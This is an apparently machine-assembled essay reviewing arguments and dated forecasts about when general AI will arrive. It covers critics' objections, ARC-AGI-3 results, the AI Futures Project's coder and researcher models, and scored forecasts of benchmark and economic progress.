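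One of Marcus's favourite examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple's 2025 study *The Illusion of Thinking* found that reasoning models solved it with a few disks but failed completely with more. Marcus takes this as evidence that the models never learned the general method.

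The collapse might also occur even if a model knows the method, because it occasionally makes a mistake and one mistake ruins the answer. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer and the number of chances to make a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
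| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that knew the method would therefore also seem to collapse between five and ten disks. LeCun used the same arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models must fail at long answers, because a small chance of error at each token accumulates. His argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models partly overcome this because they learn to check earlier steps.

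Models can also write and run a short program that solves the puzzle. Marcus would count this as support for his view, because he favours neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and conventional programs handle logic and planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University study of such a hybrid. It succeeded on 95% of attempts at a three-block version of the puzzle, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that neither had seen, the hybrid succeeded on 78% of attempts and the neural models on none. The puzzle has exact rules, which favours a planner that works with such rules, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

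Marcus welcomed GPT-6 Astra's written models of games as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system a genuine advance and said the key question was how robust its ability to write such models is. Evidence from real work still supports his view on reliability, since the estimated 80% horizon of OpenAI's research agents barely changed between March and October 2026.

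By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged a case that reliability was improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is a weaker claim than saying the systems can't become reliable. Investors could lose money even if the same methods reach general AI a few years later than they had hoped.

### Learning from little experience

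Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He argued that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, so models resemble the first student and their scores overstate their usefulness.

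Driving gives a rough idea of how much more experience machines need than people to learn a skill. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice to get a licence, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in some ways, since its cars did not need all those miles to learn, and a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

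Poor generalisation need not prevent general AI if developers can supply enough practice. A company can train a model once and then run millions of copies, so it is worth giving the model far more practice than any person gets. But nobody can practise running a large company ten thousand times, and a simulation would have to be very accurate to replace real experience.

Sutskever concludes that the field has returned to an "age of research", but "with big computers". According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* (2026), his company plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year and says it studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. He disagrees with advocates of scaling about how to reach general AI, but he still expects AI to one day do everything that people can do, as TechRadar's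 *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* reports.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said in an October 2025 interview with the same podcast that models could not use computers well, handled images and sound too poorly, and lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee remembers what they were told earlier in the week, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it starts each task afresh unless someone puts the information back in its context.

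The computer-use item on Karpathy's list already looks out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Continual learning is harder to judge, because notes and long contexts can replace some of it. Notes can record facts and instructions, but it is less clear that they can give a model the kind of skill a person gains from months of practice.

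### Sutton's argument for general methods

Advocates of scaling often answer such lists with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that relied on large-scale search or learning eventually won. Compute becomes much cheaper over a researcher's career, and a general method can use the extra compute while a hand-built one soon stops improving.

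This is a good reason to doubt that general AI needs hand-written rules for reasoning, but a much weaker reason to bet on language models, since JEPA and other learning methods can use more compute too. Sutton has come to doubt language models because they learn mainly by imitating people instead of from their own experience. R&D World reports that he praised Marcus for having argued "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs", and calls this a reversal. But in his essay, Sutton recommended search and learning in general and never claimed that predicting text would be enough.

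The history is also less one-sided than the essay suggests. People designed the Transformer, and its design saved a great deal of compute. Marcus's favourite counterexample is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built specifically to predict the structure of proteins and other molecules.

### ARC-AGI as a test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. On this view, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough training data. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting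 and symmetry.

Chollet was right for several years that pre-training alone would not solve ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in compute. Then o3 reached as much as 88% by reasoning at length. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, was about 3% at first but has since risen to about 95%. Developers can generate similar puzzles for training, so practice may explain part of the rise, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with the view that today's combined methods can't handle new problems.

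ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games in 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new model's results under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The provider's set-up preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories so the model could reuse earlier work. The table shows the score and the cost of the whole test at four levels of reasoning effort.

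| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With its own notes alone, Astra benefited greatly from thinking harder. With its reasoning preserved, extra effort made almost no difference. Much of its difficulty in the standard set-up therefore seems to have come from losing track of what it had already worked out. (More effort also made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.)

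The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% score is arguably fairer for comparing it with people, who also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and that he now expects AGI sooner.

These results counter the claim that such systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world from a little interaction. However, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize does not regard them as proof of general AI, because its games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a high score on any benchmark does not show that a system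 will perform robustly under new conditions.

The test also measures efficiency only within a game. It doesn't count the vast amount of text and practice Astra needed beforehand, so it doesn't address Sutskever's objection. It doesn't test continual learning in Karpathy's sense either, since a game is short and the model's parameters never change. Because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from a new idea.

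### How long a missing discovery would take

Some developers expect further inventions too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that a new architecture will bring as big a gain as the Transformer did over the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But in the remarks Marcus quotes, Altman says only that such a design probably exists, not that general AI depends on it.

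In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if general AI requires another advance as large as the Transformer, this would not imply a long wait. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for *t* years will probably last about *t* years more. He applied it to the period without another advance as large as the Transformer, which was nine years old in 2026.

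The rule follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. If the remaining wait is *W*, the share of the gap that has already passed is *t* / (*t* + *W*), and this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is at most *x* years if the share is at least *t* / (*t* + *x*), so

chance of an advance within *x* years = 1 − *t* / (*t* + *x*) = *x* / (*t* + *x*).

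With *t* = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. The result depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. The dates below come from Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Missing advance is as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
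| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the two middle rows because LeCun thinks the field went wrong with language models but not with deep learning. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, and it is hard to say which row his view belongs in.

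Past gaps are a poor test of the rule because its median forecast is too early if made in the first half of a gap and too late if made in the second, however long the gap is. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer network, the rule would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1987, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010.

The waits are somewhat longer if an advance is assumed to be equally likely in every year. Deep learning and the Transformer are two advances in the 59 years since 1967, or about one every 30 years. At that rate, there is a 25% chance of another within about eight and a half years and a 50% chance within about 20. Counting only from 2010 gives one advance in 16 years, which shortens those waits to about five and eleven years. Alexander thinks even his own figures are too cautious, because there are many more AI researchers now and AI is beginning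 to help them.

The next large advance might not supply what is missing. A design that made training ten times cheaper, for example, might matter as much as the Transformer and still not provide continual learning. If half of such advances would supply what is missing, the chance of getting it from the next one within three years falls from 25% to about 12%.

Alexander expects little delay after the discovery, because companies already have the chips to scale up a new method. He also thinks that if language models stopped improving, companies would find a replacement within months by trying ideas that researchers already have. This second claim is more doubtful, since it assumes that one of those ideas works. His main point still holds, because even the slower estimates leave a substantial chance of a suitable discovery within a decade. Expecting today's methods to fail is therefore not enough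 reason to conclude that general AI is far away.

### What would count against each side

Marcus made the clearest commitment at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include understanding a new film and writing large programs without bugs. In September 2026, Marcus estimated that Astra might be able to do one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

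Chollet has also named a test. He has said that general AI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. The other critics' arguments imply tests of their own:

- **LeCun** would be wrong if a system that learned mainly by predicting text could reliably foresee the results of physical actions in unfamiliar places.
- **Sutskever** would be wrong if today's training methods produced a model that learned a new kind of job from about as many examples as a person needs.
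- **Karpathy's** main gap would close if a model kept getting better at one job for months, from ordinary instructions and experience, as a good employee does.

Advocates of scaling also need a test that could count against their view, or they can blame every failure on the model being too small. The clearest evidence against them would be several years in which effective compute grew at its usual pace but success on long, messy work did not improve. The record of OpenAI's research agents covers only seven months, which is too short for this test.

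## 2025–2026: the dated forecasts and how they have fared

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace every human researcher at a leading AI company would probably arrive in 2027. The AI Impacts survey, published two months earlier, had forecast AI able to do every task in 2042 and every occupation in 2098. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones and partly because the forecasters disagree about the same evidence.

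### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's best-known work is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and goes on to build increasingly capable successors. A scenario this specific can't be right in every detail. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland puts the chance that the scenario is right about the kind of goals the AI systems adopt at perhaps 10% or 20%.

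The group now forecasts dates for three milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than general AI.

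OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman called this an internal goal that the company might completely fail to reach, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", its chief executive's term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true.

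The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest match to reality. This does not mean the experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slower could give the same answer if they expected that share of the panel to judge otherwise. The institute clarified this in its report after a critic pointed out the problem.

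| Forecaster | Issued | Milestone | Method | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Trends and simulation | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | Trends and simulation | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| AI Impacts | September 2026 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Survey from December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Feasibility, not adoption |
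| AI Impacts | September 2026 | Every occupation | Same survey | 50% by 2098 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2025 | "Rapid" scenario | Panel | 23% of panel will choose it in 2030 | Forecasts the panel's verdict |
| OpenAI | 2025, since repeated | Automated AI researcher | Company goal | March 2028 | A target, not a median |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Company statement | By early 2027 | – |

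The AI Impacts dates are the oldest evidence in the table, because the researchers answered before most reasoning models existed. Their date for machines that can do every task has moved closer with each survey. It was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. A new survey might well give an even earlier date, though three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a trend.

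### Three ways to date the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then simulates when the leading company will have that much. It originally estimated the requirement from METR's time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate it, called "anchors", based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

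A forecaster using the time horizon has to choose the task length that corresponds to an automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year of work at 80% success, and estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best models' 80% horizon at about 3 hours in April 2026. At Kokotajlo's estimated rate, going from 3 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 9.4 doublings, or about 37 months, until mid-2029.

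Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, so he presumably expected the doublings to get faster. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether they will. The group also concedes that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite task length.

The revenue anchor links the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising about 15 points a year. The group expects this to slow, and uses growth of five- to sevenfold a year as its median for the present rate. The method also requires a guess at how much the company would earn when it first has an automated coder. If that were $1 trillion a year, for example, a company earning $65 billion would reach it in about 18 months at sixfold growth. The method is indirect, since revenue also depends on prices and on how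 much compute the company reserves for customers.

The group gives the most weight to the coding speed-up. If AI lets programmers do their work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates the excess over 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months, and the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

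time = 5 months × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months.

The speed-up would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and would reach 20 in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
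| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The present speed-up matters most, and nobody has measured it well. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026. A survey there seven months earlier gave 1.25, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

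OpenAI reports that its median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months, an answer that is harder to inflate than a direct estimate of speed-up. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, the speed-up is 100/60, or about 1.7. This figure covers research as a whole, and losing colleagues may reduce a team's output less than proportionally. Still, it is far below the twelvefold gain that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in October, which was double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

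In the full model, the excess also grows faster as AI nears the point where it can do every coding task, and automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute. All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the anchors all use the same simulation of how effective compute grows, so an error in it would move all three dates together.

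These dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. AI Futures Project adopted that condition explicitly in August, after finding that its members had been treating possible slowdowns differently. Readers who think a government or company might slow development would therefore expect later dates. The project's members also adjust the model's output by judgement. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered that chance to 60%.

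### The move to 2027

The group's medians have moved both later and earlier since "AI 2027". When the group launched its model around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecasts, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, so press accounts that still give the early 2030s are several revisions out of date.

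The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Training compute did not cause the acceleration, so it has to come from better methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, methods supply about 44% of progress. They must then be improving 2.6 times as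 fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

The post extrapolates from this in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
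| Exponential trend in employees' reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from running the model with many inputs and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. Few runs matched, so the median now depends on input combinations the group had considered unlikely. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the typical run that survives the filter, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research offer some support for this assumption, since Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research choices that can be checked. But the models did poorly on METR's November tests of judgement, so the assumption looks optimistic for open-ended research.

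The forecast also relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 for the acceleration could range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark questions. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team also had some disagreements. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

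The blogger, thezvi, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. He thinks much of the sudden revision corrects an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

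### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario's own review in August 2026 gave an estimate that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted, up from about 65% in the spring review. At a pace of 75%, the world takes about sixteen months to get as far as the scenario does in twelve. If that pace continued, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The authors are grading their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include. A critique on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, when they gave the 65% figure, the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average, but they are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. A reply on the blog notes that revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, has since passed it. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year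 in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

Part of the shortfall in research speed-up arose because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They also dropped some older predictions from the August assessment, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the spring one. By November the weakest measure had become the strongest. If METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

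The scenario fares much worse when compared with real work. The task length at which its AI succeeds 80% of the time is 111 times the length Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data, and 114 times the length for Google. The 111-fold gap equals 6.8 doublings, or more than two years at one doubling every four months. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario, because company research includes tasks that may be impossible. Even so, a scenario can be nearly on schedule for benchmarks and revenue but years early on dependable work.

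Some of its political predictions failed as well. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China's government had consolidated the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring compute. The authors say they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario also had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, which is close to the gap of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

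### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review of whether general AI will arrive by 2030, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. Many come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. They cover the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and the competition programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
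|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
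| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but actual progress was much faster still. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's forecast of a 6-hour horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

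He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. FrontierMath's rise from 40% to 94% in about nine months multiplied the odds by more than 20.

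The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a problem like these was about 2054. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but formal validation could take several years.

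In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. If either result holds, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

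These misses count more as one large surprise than as several separate ones, because the same unexpectedly fast trend raised scores in mathematics, coding and METR's tests. Most of the questions also concern work that is easy to check. The record is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on such work, but it does not show that they are underestimating progress towards general AI by as much.

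### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of large economic effects have done worse. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. Even revenue far above forecast can leave total output almost unchanged, because the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in July is about a third of 1% of the US economy.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, had made a similar point at the start of 2026. He said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like "AI 2027" to happen, and that enormous real-world inertia would delay complete social change. The arrival of capable models since then has not contradicted his claim about inertia.

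Company leaders have a mixed record. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, gives a harsher score of one success in five settled predictions. AI did reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But it was not writing 90% of code on Dario Amodei's schedule, or smarter than any human by the end of 2025, as Elon Musk had predicted. In the site's judgement, AI agents also did not join the workforce that year, as Altman had said they would.

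The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. The website counts a prediction as a miss whether it comes true a year late or never, and it selects the most publicized predictions. Its list also includes Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which missed by much more than a year.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could exist while AI still failed at law or management, and automating all occupations would include manual ones. The two groups' closest milestones are TED-AI and the survey's "every task". The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while survey respondents gave "every task" an even chance by 2042. These dates are about fourteen years apart, and the respondents had none of the evidence from 2025 and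 2026.

Forecasters also disagree about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's, so it is 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked software tasks as on typical company tasks.

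If both horizons double every 131 days, ordinary work is about two years behind, and a forecaster can add two years. Redwood Research's estimate fits this view, since it suggests that the gap between METR's tasks and company work is not growing quickly, but Naam's figures for 80% success suggest that it is. If reliability on messy work improves much more slowly, the wait could be decades, and forecasters could not use benchmark progress to predict its length with much confidence.

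The possibility that AI will speed up AI research widens the spread of forecasts further, because the date depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. Even people within the AI Futures Project treat this effect differently. In August the group changed its model to include the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast transitions less likely. Halstead also assumed a 25% chance that hidden bottlenecks would make the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months. Lifland instead shortened his estimate of that step, because he expects AI to speed up chip production too.

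People also learn different lessons from past failures. Those who remember Hinton's forecast about radiologists, or Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010, will discount any near date, while those who have just read Todd's table will discount the sceptics. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The cautious forecasts failed mostly on benchmarks, and the bold ones mostly on jobs and on claims about AI surpassing people in general. Both records matter for dating general AI, which would require both kinds of progress.

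Small differences in these judgements can produce very different medians. Suppose several people agree that general AI will arrive between 2027 and 2035 if today's methods are enough, with every year equally likely, and between 2035 and 2095 if they are not. They disagree only about how likely today's methods are to be enough.

| Chance that today's methods are enough | Median date |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2032 |
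| 60% | 2033 |
| 40% | 2045 |
| 20% | 2057 |

Lowering the probability from 80% to 60% hardly moves the median, but lowering it from 60% to 40% delays the median by more than eleven years. Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on one hard question can therefore seem to disagree widely when they compare medians. Comparing their probabilities of general AI before 2035 would show how close they are.
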